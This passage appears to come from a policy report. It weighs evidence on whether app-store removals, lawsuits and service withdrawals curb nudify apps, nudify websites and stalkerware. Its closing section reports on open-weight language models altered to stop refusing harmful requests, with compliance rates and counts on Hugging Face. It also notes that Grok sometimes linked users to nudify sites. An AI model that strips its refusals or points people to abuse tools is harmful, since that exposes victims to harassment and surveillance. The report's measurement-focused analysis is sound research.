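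The download totals include many people who installed a photo editor for tasks such as removing a stranger from a holiday picture and never used it to undress anyone. The totals also include downloads from before an app could make sexual images. If a photo editor had gained 500 million downloads over ten years and added an AI tool last month that will undress people, all 500 million would count. Apple disputed the "nudify" label for some of the editing apps, and the project did not say how many of the 135 apps could produce a fully nude image.

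Revenue figures have the same weakness, since the $3.9 billion that the 135 apps had earned over their lifetimes came from every feature they sold. That sum is what the apps took in, though Sherman presents it as revenue that Apple and Google made from nudify apps. The stores keep up to 30% of in-app purchases, so their share would be at most about $1.2 billion, and only part of that would come from sexual images. Sherman also gives Grok as an example of a nudify app, although the April audit excluded it because Grok refused to undress the people in the test pictures.

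The number of apps removed also doesn't measure the effect on users. Suppose an audit finds 50 apps, and one of them gets 90% of new installs. If the store removes the other 49, it takes down 98% of the apps but affects only 10% of new installs. None of the audits reported how many people were installing the removed apps in the weeks before removal.

The audits show that enforcement failed. Both companies had rules against these apps, yet in April testers could find them by typing "nudify" into the search box, and Apple was selling adverts for some of them. The audits don't show whether removals reduce use. Auditors can find only the apps that got past a store's checks, so they cannot tell how many the store stopped. They could find 100 nudify apps whether developers had submitted 1,000 and the store had rejected 900, or developers had submitted 100 and the store had rejected none.

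### Following installs after a removal

To test whether removals work, a study would have to count installs of every nudify app on the store, including new ones, instead of tracking which apps are listed. Counting installs of only the removed apps would not be enough, because new installs of those apps from that store fall to zero by definition. Researchers could identify replacements by looking for the same developer, the same servers or nearly the same code, much as the WIRED investigation linked apps that appeared unrelated.

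Researchers could use one store as a comparison group for the other. If Apple removes an app that Google keeps, the app's installs on Android phones give a rough idea of what would have happened on iPhones without the removal. The 38 apps that were on both stores in January would be a good place to start, if one company removed some of them before the other did.

Suppose the nudify apps that Apple removes had 100,000 installs a week on iPhones, and other nudify apps had 150,000. After the removal, the others rise to 210,000. Over the same period, installs of both groups grow by 10% on Android, where Google removed nothing. If iPhone installs would have grown at the same rate without the removal, they would have reached 110,000 and 165,000. The remaining apps therefore gained 45,000 installs because of the removal, so about 41% of the 110,000 lost installs moved to them. Ignoring the Android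 growth would give an estimate of 60%. Total iPhone installs are 210,000 a week instead of 275,000, or 24% lower.

News coverage could distort this comparison, because a report that names an app may bring it new users on any store that still carries it. WIRED left out the names of the 13 apps in July for this reason, but the Tech Transparency Project names many of the apps it tests. Researchers would also need to include nudify websites, which people can open on any phone.

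Audits would also have to count active users, because a removed app can keep working on phones that already have it as long as the developer keeps its servers running. Weekly figures for active users and in-app spending would show how quickly use declined after removal. Apple and Google could supply much of this data, but neither has published it for any of the apps they removed in 2026.

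## Stalkerware: store removals and counts of infected phones

Outsiders cannot count how many people still use a nudify app after a store removes it. Stalkerware is easier to count because it runs on the victim's phone, where security software can sometimes detect it. Google has also banned it from the Play store since October 2020, long enough to look for lasting effects. Makers can still sell it on their own websites because Android lets people sideload apps (install them from outside the store). Sideloading is much harder on iPhones, so most of the research covers Android.

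Unlike people who use open tools, abusers who use stalkerware keep depending on the seller, as a booter's customers do, because they usually read the victim's messages and location on a website that the seller runs. This dependence should make bans more effective.

### What disappeared from Google Play

For *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence* (2018), Rahul Chatterjee and others searched Google Play for apps that could help someone spy on a partner. They found 14,461 apps and identified 2,473 as suitable for spying. Many of these were dual-use, such as apps for finding a lost phone or following a child's location. For *A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (2022), Almansoori, Gallardo and colleagues repeated the search in 2020 and extended it from English to 15 languages. Of the 2,473 apps, 411 (17%) were still in the store. All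 the apps for tracking a partner were gone, although unofficial stores still carried many of the missing apps.

Google's 2020 policy cannot explain why Almansoori and colleagues found so few of the old apps, though they suspect it was responsible. Their search ended on 13 June 2020, and Google did not add the policy until August. Earlier enforcement is a likelier cause.

Apps also leave stores for ordinary reasons, and figures in the same paper allow a rough comparison. Of the 51,868 apps the 2020 search returned, 46,370 were new, so about 5,500 had also appeared in 2018. The search found only 16% of the 2,473 spying apps from 2018 again (387 apps), compared with about 43% of the other apps from that year. Blocked searches can't explain the gap, because the search found nearly all of the 411 spying apps that were still in the store. Google probably removed many of the missing spying apps,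 although spying apps may come from small developers who abandon them sooner.

New apps could have replaced the old ones, so the share of search results that were dual-use apps is a better guide to supply. It fell from 17% in 2018 to about 7% for English searches in 2020. Across all 15 languages, it was 7.7% in 2020 and 7.3% in February 2022, more than a year after Google's rule took effect. The 7.7% may be nearer 6.6%, because the numbers behind the paper's estimate of 3,988 dual-use apps multiply to about 3,430, but most of the fall came before the rule in either case.

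These shares are rough because the 2022 search lasted one day instead of 47, and the 2020 study used a broader definition of dual-use apps than the 2018 one. A flat share after 2020 doesn't mean that Google failed to enforce its rule, which targets apps that developers promote for spying on a partner. Almansoori and colleagues found only three dual-use apps that openly advertised this.

Google Play also blocked some searches about tracking a partner. It blocked more than half of the explicit English searches that the researchers started with, but none in nine of the 15 languages. In several languages it suggested such searches, including 97 in Malay and 56 in Spanish. An abuser's chance of finding an app in the store therefore depended partly on the language they searched in.

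### Finding spying apps from what else is on a phone

Searching a store works only if researchers know which words to type. In *The Many Kinds of Creepware Used for Interpersonal Attacks*, Roundy, Mendelberg and colleagues (2020) instead used anonymous records of the apps on about 50 million Android devices with Norton's security software. They considered an app suspicious if it often appeared on the same phones as known spying apps.

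They started with 18 known spying apps. Their program gave a high score to any phone with one of these apps, then gave every app the average score of the phones it was on. It repeated these steps so that newly suspicious apps would raise the scores of other phones. A rare app could get a high score by chance, so the program also lowered the scores of apps that appeared on few phones. In the simplest version, if an app is on *n* phones and *k* of them also have a known spying app, its score is

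(*k* + 0.09)/(*n* + 185.09).

An app found on only one phone, which also has a spying app, scores about 0.006 instead of 1. An app found on 1,000 phones, 500 of which have a spying app, scores 0.42 instead of 0.5, so the adjustment lowers the score much less for common apps.

The researchers then checked the 1,000 highest-scoring apps by hand and found 857 that were useful for attacking people or defending against attacks, including 372 surveillance apps. They reported 1,095 apps to Google, which removed 813 (74%). That is a higher share than either company removed after the January 2026 nudify audit, but the 1,095 apps also included tools for harassment, impersonation and fraud.

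Roundy and colleagues say that new apps tend to replace removed ones, but they did not measure how quickly. When they repeated the analysis with data from May 2018 to May 2019, only 110 of the top 1,000 apps had also been in the 2017 top 1,000. The number of surveillance apps on the list rose from 372 to 445. New apps may have replaced removed ones, but the list always has 1,000 entries, so we can't tell from it whether the total supply grew. They also started the second analysis with 50 known spying apps instead of 18, which could have changed which apps made the list.

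### Spying apps sold as parental controls

Some developers kept their product but changed its description. In the later Norton data, developers promoted a larger share of surveillance apps for child safety. One app sold as a family locator had previously been called a girlfriend tracker. Another app, focused on child safety, often appeared on the same phones as apps for catching a cheating partner, which suggests that some buyers were not monitoring children.

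Some stalkerware companies began advertising to parents and employers instead of suspicious partners because they feared prosecution, not because stores removed their apps. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (Maier, Tanczer and Klausner, 2025) cites research that links the change to a 2014 US criminal case against the makers of the spying app StealthGenie. Google's rules may later have encouraged more developers to do the same.

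Maier and colleagues also tested how much Google Play's rules affect what an app does. Between May and November 2024, they compared 20 popular parental control apps from the store with 20 that people could only sideload. They examined each app's code and permissions and used it for about half an hour on a test device.

| | 20 sideloaded apps | 20 Google Play apps |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised their names | 17 | 0 |
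| Average number of permissions that Android classes as dangerous | 21 | 11.8 |
| Had no features specific to parental control | 5 | 0 |
| Had safeguards such as reminders that monitoring is on | Almost none | 17 |

Only sideloaded apps offered to record what the phone's user typed or to switch on the camera remotely. The sellers of 12 sideloaded apps promoted them for monitoring dating apps, which are for adults. The store's ban on disguises seems to work inside the store, and an abuser who wants a hidden app usually has to look elsewhere. However, the researchers chose the sideloaded apps because they were not in the store, so the comparison cannot show whether the rules made any developer remove a spying feature or only led developers with such features to sell elsewhere.

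It is also unclear how many of these apps count as stalkerware. One public detection list included eight of the 20 sideloaded apps, while another included 16. Some apps on Google Play also appeared on the first list, including a family tracker with more than 100 million downloads. Including dual-use apps can double a count of stalkerware, or raise it even further.

Store reviews also miss some spyware. The Hacker News' *Commercial iPhone Spyware UltraMob Went Undetected on Apple's App Store* (2026) describes a program that posed as a support app and targeted iPhone users in Italy. Apple removed it after six months. UltraMob was commercial spyware and may not have been a tool for spying on partners, but its disguise resembles that of the nudify apps that passed review as language courses.

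### When the abuser is holding the phone

Someone who sideloads an app has to change settings and approve permissions, and Google has added more of these steps over the years. Jadhav, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Thwart Me If You Can*, examined whether Android's changes had made stalkerware less capable. They analysed 8,421 samples from 3,143 apps. The Coalition Against Stalkerware, an alliance of security companies, victims' groups and digital rights groups, had collected the samples by December 2022.

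The researchers searched each sample's code for nine abilities, such as tracking location, reading messages and recording calls. If an Android update had blocked one of these abilities, apps written for later versions should have lacked it, but all nine were still present. Android 11, for example, restricted access to phone numbers, but 136 of the 335 samples written for Android 11 or later could still log calls.

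The main reason is that Android lets whoever is holding the phone approve permission requests, and with stalkerware that person is often the abuser. Kaspersky's *The state of stalkerware in 2022* also notes that an abuser needs physical access to the phone to install the software. Some abusers instead give their victim a phone with stalkerware already installed.

Developers still seem to consider the extra steps an obstacle, because they write detailed instructions for them. Of the samples Jadhav and colleagues studied, 765 (9%) requested no permissions and served only as installation guides for other apps. About 44% of all samples called for a rooted phone, one with some of Android's built-in restrictions removed. Rooting can be difficult for beginners, so this may deter some people.

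The researchers analysed apps, not the people who tried to install them, so the study cannot show how many abusers give up halfway. The installation steps are probably a bigger obstacle for someone who has the phone for two minutes than for a partner who knows the passcode and can try again the next night.

Android also has a built-in scanner that checks sideloaded apps. It detected 13 of the 20 that Maier and colleagues tested, but 17 of the 20 came with instructions to turn it off. Jadhav and colleagues expect tighter controls from Android 14 onwards to have a significant effect, particularly on apps that misuse accessibility features to read the screen. All 20 apps that Maier and colleagues tested used these features, but the tests were on Android 12, so they don't show whether the new controls work.

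### Kaspersky's yearly counts

Detections on phones are a closer measure of harm than the number of apps in a store, because they show that someone installed the software. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, has published the longest series of detections. The series counts customers whose phones had stalkerware that Kaspersky's software recognised.

| Year | Affected users | Policy changes |
|---|---|---|
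| 2018 | 40,386 | |
| 2019 | 67,500 | |
| 2020 | More than in 2021 | Google restricts stalkerware apps and adverts from August, with the Play store ban applying from October |
| 2021 | About 32,700 | The FTC bans SpyFone in September |
| 2022 | About 29,300 | |
| 2023 | 31,031 | |
| 2024 and 2025 together | More than 34,000 | |

The first two figures come from Kaspersky's *The State of Stalkerware in 2019* (2020). The 2021 figure comes from the Coalition Against Stalkerware's *Annual Kaspersky report on stalkerware*, which called it the lowest since the series began. Kaspersky reported that the 2023 figure was 5.8% higher than the 2022 figure, which puts the 2022 total at about 29,300.

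The number of affected users in 2021 was 52% lower than in 2019, but only 19% lower than in 2018. The year 2019 was unusual, with the monthly count rising from 4,483 in January to 11,052 in December. The fall after 2019 is consistent with a strong effect of Google's ban, but the ban applied for only the last three months of 2020, after the pandemic had changed how much time couples spent together. Monthly figures for 2020 and 2021 would be needed to show whether the fall began before October 2020.

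The series is even less useful for judging the effect of the FTC's decision to ban SpyFone, an American stalkerware company, from the surveillance business. The worldwide count fell by about 10% in 2022 and then rose slightly. The United States had only 5.6% of Kaspersky's affected users in 2019. If its share was similar in 2021, ending stalkerware there entirely would have reduced the worldwide count by about 6%, too little to distinguish from normal variation. SpyFone was also just one of many sellers.

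Kaspersky's *Half of adults have experienced tech-enabled abuse, but most don’t recognize it* (2026) reports more than 34,000 affected users in 2024–2025 and 127,000 over five years. The totals for 2021, 2022 and 2023 add up to about 93,000, so the 34,000 must be the total for both later years rather than an annual figure. That is an average of about 17,000 a year, 45% below the 2023 figure. Kaspersky also identified 33 new families of stalkerware, so developers were still producing it.

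### What else could change the count

Kaspersky lost customers during those two years, after the United States banned sales of its software in 2024 and Google removed its apps from the Play store. Fewer customers would mean fewer detections even if stalkerware was just as common. The number of detections is roughly

customers × share of phones with stalkerware × share of cases detected.

Suppose the number of customers and the share of cases detected each fell by 20% between 2019 and 2021. Together, these changes would reduce the count by 36%, so the share of phones with stalkerware would have to fall by only 24% to produce the observed 52% fall. These percentages are hypothetical, but we can't rule them out from a count of users without the number of phones scanned.

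Detection could easily change by that much. Jadhav and colleagues submitted their samples to VirusTotal, which runs files through about 60 security programs. On average, only 29% of the programs flagged a sample. About half of the samples are listed as first reaching VirusTotal after 2022, although the Coalition had collected them all by the end of that year. Unless that category includes 2022, many security companies may have learned of these samples late. When a company adds a popular app to its detection list, it will find more stalkerware even if installations haven't increased.

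Another security company, Avast, found the opposite trend, with the risk of encountering stalkerware on a phone rising by 239% over three years, according to the Coalition Against Stalkerware's *Report shows stalkerware is not declining*, which covers 2022. Avast measured a risk instead of a total, so its number of customers should affect the result less. The two companies also have different customers and may detect different apps. At least one of the trends must be a poor guide to worldwide use.

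The totals differ widely too. Roundy and colleagues found 107 full-featured surveillance apps on the devices of 172,000 Norton customers in 2017. Kaspersky reported less than a quarter as many affected users for 2018. However, Roundy and colleagues suspect that some of the devices belonged to attackers who wanted protection from the risky software they were trying out. After excluding unusual devices, they found that Norton's app had been there before the surveillance app on about 87% of the rest.

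The effect of the pandemic is also uncertain. Almansoori and colleagues cite reports that abusers used dual-use apps much more during lockdowns. But someone at home with a partner all day has less need to track their location, so the use of location trackers could have fallen while the use of hidden message readers rose.

Abusers may also have switched to methods that don't require stalkerware. Tseng, Bellini and colleagues (2020), in *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, studied five forums where people discussed spying on a partner and found that breaking into accounts and tricking the victim were common alternatives to spyware. Other methods include monitoring a home router and hiding a recording device, according to *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025), which cites a survey that found more than 2,000 spying devices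 on sale. *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024) points out that some of these methods need no extra software. A scan for stalkerware would miss a shared account or a tracking tag in a bag.

These alternatives existed before Google's ban. Nicola Dell, who helped run a technology clinic for abuse survivors in New York, told Route Fifty (2019) that abusers "very frequently" used ordinary location-sharing and parental apps. Abusers may have used them more after 2020, but none of these studies followed the same people or measured each method over time. If many switched, the fall in detections would overstate how much the ban protected victims.

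### Data breaches and prosecutions

Data breaches suggest that security companies see only a small part of the market. Maier and colleagues mention breaches that exposed more than 60,000 users of one spying app and 130,000 accounts at two other sellers. In May 2024, a breach at another seller revealed almost 2.4 million email addresses. Some of the people with these addresses may never have installed anything, but the number of addresses is about 70 times the total Kaspersky reported for 2024 and 2025.

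Some sellers stay in business after a breach. Three of the products involved in these breaches were among the 20 sideloaded apps that Maier and colleagues tested in 2024. Their sample could not include sellers that had already closed, so it does not show how often sellers close after a breach.

Shutting down a seller should do more than removing its app from a store. If the seller's website and servers go offline, abusers lose access to new data from phones that already have the software. Some spying could continue, because 39% of the samples that Jadhav and colleagues studied could receive commands by text message. Customers could also buy a competing app, but they would need the victim's phone again to install it.

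Prosecutors can also reach sellers who never depended on a store, but they rarely do. In January 2026, the US government obtained a guilty plea from a consumer spyware seller. *Stalkerware Vendor's Guilty Plea* (Lee, 2026) called the plea a rare legal victory. It came too late to affect Kaspersky's figures, which end in 2025.

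## Web traffic to nudify sites after lawsuits and loss of services

Customers of nudify websites, like those of stalkerware sellers, have to keep coming back because the program runs on the operator's machines. The operators depend on other companies to keep their sites online, sign customers in, take payments and send new visitors. San Francisco sued some of the operators in 2024, and a few companies have stopped serving them. If these measures work, fewer people should visit the sites.

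### What a nudify site needs

*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 popular sites in July 2024. The researchers went through each site's pages, prices and sign-up steps but did not make any images. Nineteen specialised in undressing women. At the cheapest paid tier, an image cost 31 cents on average.

Twelve of the 20 sites let customers sign in with a Google account. Seventeen accepted cryptocurrency, eight accepted PayPal and seven accepted credit cards. Eight had affiliate schemes, which paid promoters 25–50% of the money from customers they brought in. Five sold other businesses access to their image generator for $20 to $299. Someone can therefore open a nudify site without running a model, and closing that site does not shut down its supplier.

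Larger surveys found that a few big companies served most of the sites. Lakatos reviewed 85 sites in a July 2025 article for Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. Together, the sites averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. Amazon or Cloudflare hosted or delivered content for 62 of them, and 53 offered Google sign-in.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue surveyed 181 sites in March 2026 for *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026). Cloudflare served 104 of them, and Namecheap had registered the domain names of 65. The institute does not suggest that these companies knew what the sites were selling. It argues that a few providers could disrupt many sites, but that operators would soon move elsewhere unless the providers acted together. Many operators also have spare sites. Among 28 sites that it examined more closely, the institute found at least 12 groups of domains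 that seemed to share an operator.

### How far to trust the visit counts

Only a site's operator and its service providers can see how many people visit it. Traffic firms such as SimilarWeb record the browsing of a sample of people, combine it with other data and scale up the result. Suppose a firm captures one visit in 1,000, and each visitor comes five times a month. An estimate of 10 million monthly visits would then be based on data from about 2,000 people, and chance alone could easily move it by 4% in either direction.

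The sample may also be unrepresentative, since people who visit nudify sites may avoid using a browser that reports their activity. This matters less for trends, because if a firm misses half the visits every month, it will undercount traffic but still measure its growth correctly. Domain changes are a bigger problem, because visits to the old domain collapse even if every customer follows the site to the new one.

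Some estimates leave out most of the traffic. The marketing agency Growtika (2026) notes that its figures from the firm Ahrefs cover only visits from search results. Search results accounted for a quarter of visits to the ten busiest nudify sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's survey.

The published totals also cover different sites. An earlier study by the same institute, described in 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media*, covered 31 sites. Indicator later tracked ten leading ones.

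| Period | Source | Sites | Measure | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Graphika, reported by Murphy | 34 services | Visitors | 24 million |
| 2025 | Lakatos | 85 | Visitors | 18.5 million |
| 2025 | Institute for Strategic Dialogue, reported by 404 Media | 31 | Visits | 21 million |
| October 2025 | Indicator | 10 leading sites | Visits | Over 10 million |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | Institute for Strategic Dialogue | 181 | Visitors | 40 million |
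| December 2025 to February 2026 | Institute for Strategic Dialogue | 10 busiest of the 181 | Visits | 54 million |

Someone who opens a site ten times in a month makes ten visits but counts as one visitor. In a total across several sites, a person who uses three of them probably counts as three visitors.

The total in the last row is more than five times Indicator's figure from a few months earlier. Growth probably doesn't explain most of the difference, because the institute also counted face-swapping sites and general image editors that people can misuse. These totals can't be compared to show a trend.

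Indicator found that visits to its ten sites were 4% higher in October 2025 than six months earlier, a change small enough to be an error in the estimates. One much-reported site had 1.98 million visits that month, more than twice its average from December 2024 to May 2025. That site therefore gained at least 990,000 monthly visits, while the ten sites together gained only about 400,000. If it was one of the ten, the other nine lost roughly 600,000 monthly visits in total, or about 7%. This calculation is rough because the two baselines cover slightly different months, but it illustrates how a steady total can hide losses at some sites and gains at another.

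### San Francisco sues the operators

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in August 2024, and the case later grew to 22. By February 2026, two defendants had settled, and Chiu expected default judgments (rulings against defendants who do not respond) against at least three others. He said that 11 of the original 16 sites had shut down, "at least in California" (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*).

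A site that blocks visitors from California may still serve everyone else, and Californians can get around the block with a VPN. Some of the 11 sites might also have closed without a lawsuit. When Gibson and colleagues did their final checks in July 2024, a month before Chiu sued, four of the 24 sites they had found were already offline.

Nobody seems to have published visits to the 11 sites before and after they closed, or checked where their customers went. Indicator's figures show only that visits to leading sites were no lower 14 months after the lawsuit than six months before it. Visits might have grown faster without the lawsuit.

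A judgment may also fail to reach the people who run a site. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography*, published in February 2024, found that older pages of the site whose visits later doubled named a company as the owner. Chiu expected a default judgment against that company. If the company no longer runs the site, or never did, the judgment may change very little.

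### Warning letters and domain seizures in 2026

In May 2026, the FTC wrote to 12 nudify sites that it said had no process for victims to request the removal of images (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites*, 2026). The TAKE IT DOWN Act had just begun to require such a process. But a site could add a request form and keep selling images, so full compliance might not reduce its traffic.

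Seizing a domain is more drastic, because the address stops leading to the site. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries*, American authorities seized two domains in June, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice after the two countries shared evidence. Those sites published finished images and were not nudify tools.

In September, New York prosecutors seized 12 more domains under a court order. The sites had sold deepfakes and used the likenesses of 1,200 people, according to the Manhattan District Attorney's Office (*Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). Greig (2026) reported in *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites* that users could also create deepfakes on the sites. The district attorney would not say whether he planned arrests or charges.

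Visit counts from after either seizure do not seem to be public. After the booter seizures of December 2022, the sites that came back had far fewer visits, but the number of attacks soon recovered. If deepfake sites followed the same pattern, individual businesses would suffer heavy losses, but the number of images people make would change much less.

### Where the visitors come from

A company can cut off only the visitors who reach a site through its services. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue used SimilarWeb to estimate how people reached the ten most visited sites in its survey between December 2025 and February 2026.

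| Route to the site | Visits in three months | Share | Who could close the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, such as typing the address | 84.5 million | 52.5% | Hosts and domain registrars |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% | Search engines |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% | Owners of those websites |
| Social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% | Social media companies |
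| Display adverts | 4.4 million | 2.7% | Advertising networks |

The institute reported more than 5.7 million visits from social media over the three months, or about 1.9 million a month. YouTube was the largest source, with 1.82 million, followed by X with 1.3 million. Search engines sent seven times as many visits as all social media combined. Google, Bing and Yahoo each returned links to nudify tools on the first page of results for simple searches.

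These shares probably understate how much adverts and social media matter for recruiting new customers. Suppose someone discovers a site through an advert and later returns nine times by typing the address. Only 10% of their visits come from the advert, but they would not have found the site without it.

#### Meta's promise to remove adverts

Meta promised in June 2025 to crack down on adverts for nudify tools, but the adverts kept appearing. Indicator found at least 9,156 on Facebook and Instagram between 10 September and late 2025, and more than 25,000 over the whole year. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* reports at least 4,431 since 4 December. Meta removed some adverts, but there is no date after which they stopped, so a before-and-after comparison can't show what happens when one company withdraws a service.

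Even removing every advert from Meta's platforms might barely have changed total visits to the leading sites. Facebook and Instagram together sent the ten busiest sites about 855,000 visits in three months, or 0.5% of the total. Counting all visits from display adverts as Meta's too would raise the share to only about 3%. The true share could be higher because some adverts send people through an intermediate website, so their visits may be recorded as coming from an ordinary link.

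Indicator found that most of the adverts promoted smaller sites and apps, which had tens of thousands of monthly visits or downloads. The biggest services relied more on links from adult websites and on repeat customers. The main effect of an advert ban might therefore be to keep small sites from growing, which researchers would miss if they counted visits only to the top ten sites.

#### How promoters adapted

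Patane's *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a Graphika report covering August 2025 to March 2026, describes how promoters responded to moderation. Adverts stopped mentioning undressing and began offering "spicy" or "naughty" videos. Some promoters planted articles on university and government websites, which search engines tend to rank highly.

On X, a network of about 45,000 accounts, most of them probably automated, posted more than 74,000 messages for one service in 11 months. The accounts averaged fewer than two posts each, so suspending them one at a time would remove very little. But Patane also found that posts from the ten most active accounts got almost no response, so a high post count is weak evidence that many people visited the service.

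The report contains no visit counts. It shows that promoters found ways around the rules, but not whether the workarounds were as effective as the old methods. Someone who sees an advert for "spicy" videos may not realise that it leads to a nudify tool, so the sites could have lost customers because of the new wording.

### What happened when payment companies closed accounts

Payment companies have cut off service more decisively, at least to individual accounts. In a 2024 investigation, Bellingcat found that four linked nudify services disguised some sales as purchases of video game items. After Bellingcat contacted the companies involved, a PayPal account disappeared, a Stripe account stopped working, Patreon suspended an account and a game marketplace suspended two sellers.

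The services had other ways to get paid. Bellingcat counted more than a dozen payment options at two of them, many of which had appeared and disappeared within weeks. It estimated that the four services had received tens of millions of visits in the previous four months, but it did not report traffic after the accounts closed.

By 2026, operators had developed more workarounds. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined 28 sites closely and found that their card payment buttons often led to companies that convert the money into cryptocurrency. At least four sites accepted Telegram's in-app currency, which people can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. One busy site recruited people to collect payments through their personal accounts.

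It is hard to tell whether the big payment companies have become less important. Gibson and colleagues found PayPal on eight of 20 sites in 2024, while the institute's automated scan detected it on only 20 of 181 in 2026. But the scan detected cryptocurrency on just 24 of the 181 sites, compared with 17 of Gibson's 20, so it must have missed many payment options. It also detected company names and logos on sites that may not have accepted those payments.

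Visits are a poor measure of how losing payment services affects a site. Fourteen of the 20 sites in the 2024 study offered something for free, so people who cannot pay may still visit. If half the paying customers gave up, an operator could lose half its income while its traffic hardly changed. Four sites offered discounts of 10–20% for paying in cryptocurrency, which may mean that many customers prefer to use a card. When customers of the booter vDOS could no longer use PayPal, few switched to Bitcoin.

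Gibson and colleagues are hopeful about this kind of pressure because researchers were able to halt a spam network after tracing all of its profits to three banks. Cryptocurrency does not need a bank, but most of the nudify sites used payment gateways, companies that make it easier for customers to pay in cryptocurrency. Governments could pressure these companies.

The operator of a nudify site has more reason than Civitai did to respond to payment pressure by looking for another way to get paid. Civitai removed its models of real people to try to keep its payment services, and still had many other models to offer. A nudify site would have to give up its main product to comply.

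### Did withdrawing services fail, or did hardly anyone try it?

Indicator suggests that traffic held steady at least partly because most companies kept serving nudify sites, though it could also mean that the sites survive whatever other companies do. Figures on Google sign-in support Indicator's explanation. Twelve of 20 sites offered it in July 2024 (60%), 53 of 85 in the July 2025 study (62%) and six of ten leading sites in October 2025 (60%). The samples differ, but they show no sign that Google was withdrawing. Cloudflare still served more than half of the 181 sites in March 2026.

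Companies have withdrawn too little hosting, sign-in and search support to judge whether doing so works. The case that withdrawal failed is stronger for payments and adverts, because operators found replacements. But companies mostly closed individual accounts or removed individual adverts, often after a journalist or researcher had found them, so their action was more like blocking one piracy site than blocking 53 at once.

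If Google withdrew sign-in from every nudify site on the same day, researchers could compare traffic to those sites with traffic to the roughly 40% that never offered it. They would also need to check total visits, because some users might move to the sites that never had it. The effect might be small, since customers can usually register with an email address, but some may hesitate to give one to a nudify site.

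MrDeepfakes is the clearest case in which losing one provider closed a site, but it is weak evidence about nudify sites. Its closing notice, quoted in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, also cited a loss of data, and a large library of videos and forum posts is hard to rebuild without a backup. A nudify site mainly needs a model and a web page, which its operator can quickly put on another host.

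Two other cases have clear dates, but in both the company restricted its own product. One is the app whose mentions on Reddit fell after it changed its reward terms. Medeiros and colleagues had no visit counts for it. The other is Grok, where xAI limited image editing to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added safeguards against undressing edits on 14 January. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more than 428,000 posts on X between November and 1 April that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most were posted from late December to 11 January, compared with about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March.

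The restrictions probably contributed to this decline, since people had less reason to ask once Grok stopped complying. But news coverage had peaked at the same time as the requests, so interest might have faded anyway. Patane saw some users on X look for substitutes by asking Grok which app was best for making such images, and Grok sometimes replied with links to nudify sites. The institute published only a three-month total for the ten busiest sites, so it is unclear whether their traffic rose after mid-January.

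## Open-weight models: past removals and which lessons carry over

Unlike the operator of a nudify site, a developer who has published a model's weights cannot change or withdraw downloaded copies. Even so, companies tried to withdraw or contain three well-known models between 2022 and 2024.

### Three attempts to withdraw a model

In June 2022, the AI researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher released GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on posts from a 4chan board where many users express racist and other hateful views. The Gradient (2022) reported that his bots had already used it to write more than 30,000 posts on the board within a few days. Kilcher uploaded the model to Hugging Face, which at first kept it but disabled the feature for trying it in a browser. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, explained the decision in KCramer's thread *Decision to Post* on the model's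 page. He thought the model could help researchers study such boards and draw attention to the risks of similar models.

After further objections, Hugging Face rushed out a "gating" feature, which limits who can download a model, and applied it to GPT-4chan. Soon afterwards it disabled access completely. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere. When one user in the thread complained that the download no longer worked, another replied with links to copies. The removal may still have reduced the number of new users, since most people would never have read that thread. Nobody seems to have counted downloads of the copies.

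When Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023, it gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted a download link on 4chan, according to GNET (2023), a research network on extremism and technology. Meta responded with copyright notices, including one that led GitHub to remove a program for downloading the leaked weights, but copies continued to circulate. In July 2023, Meta released a better successor that almost anyone could download, so a later fall in use of the leaked version would not be evidence that the notices had worked.

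In August 2024, the company Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, then almost two years old, from its main Hugging Face page without a public explanation. Other people's copies stayed online. In May 2026, 4,812 of the harmful image models that Wang and colleagues found were built on Stable Diffusion 1.x or 2.x, about 22% of those with a known base model. Many of them may date from before the deletion, so the figure doesn't measure how many people obtained version 1.5 afterwards. But so many add-ons depended on these versions that people had a good reason to keep copies.

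### Language models altered to stop refusing

Most developers train their language models to refuse dangerous requests. If the weights are open, other people can alter them so that the model rarely refuses, and publish the result. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested 20 altered models with requests for content such as election disinformation and instructions for crimes. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unaltered models.

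Several teams have counted the altered models on Hugging Face. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 700,000 language models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) separated original alterations from compressed copies, which need less memory and run on ordinary computers. Two news reports, WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) and Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), relied on uploaders' own labels for their models.

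| Source | Period or date | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Up to March 2025 | Altered models | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Original altered models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| WYSU | May 2026 | Models altered by one common method | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three labels | Over 6,500 |

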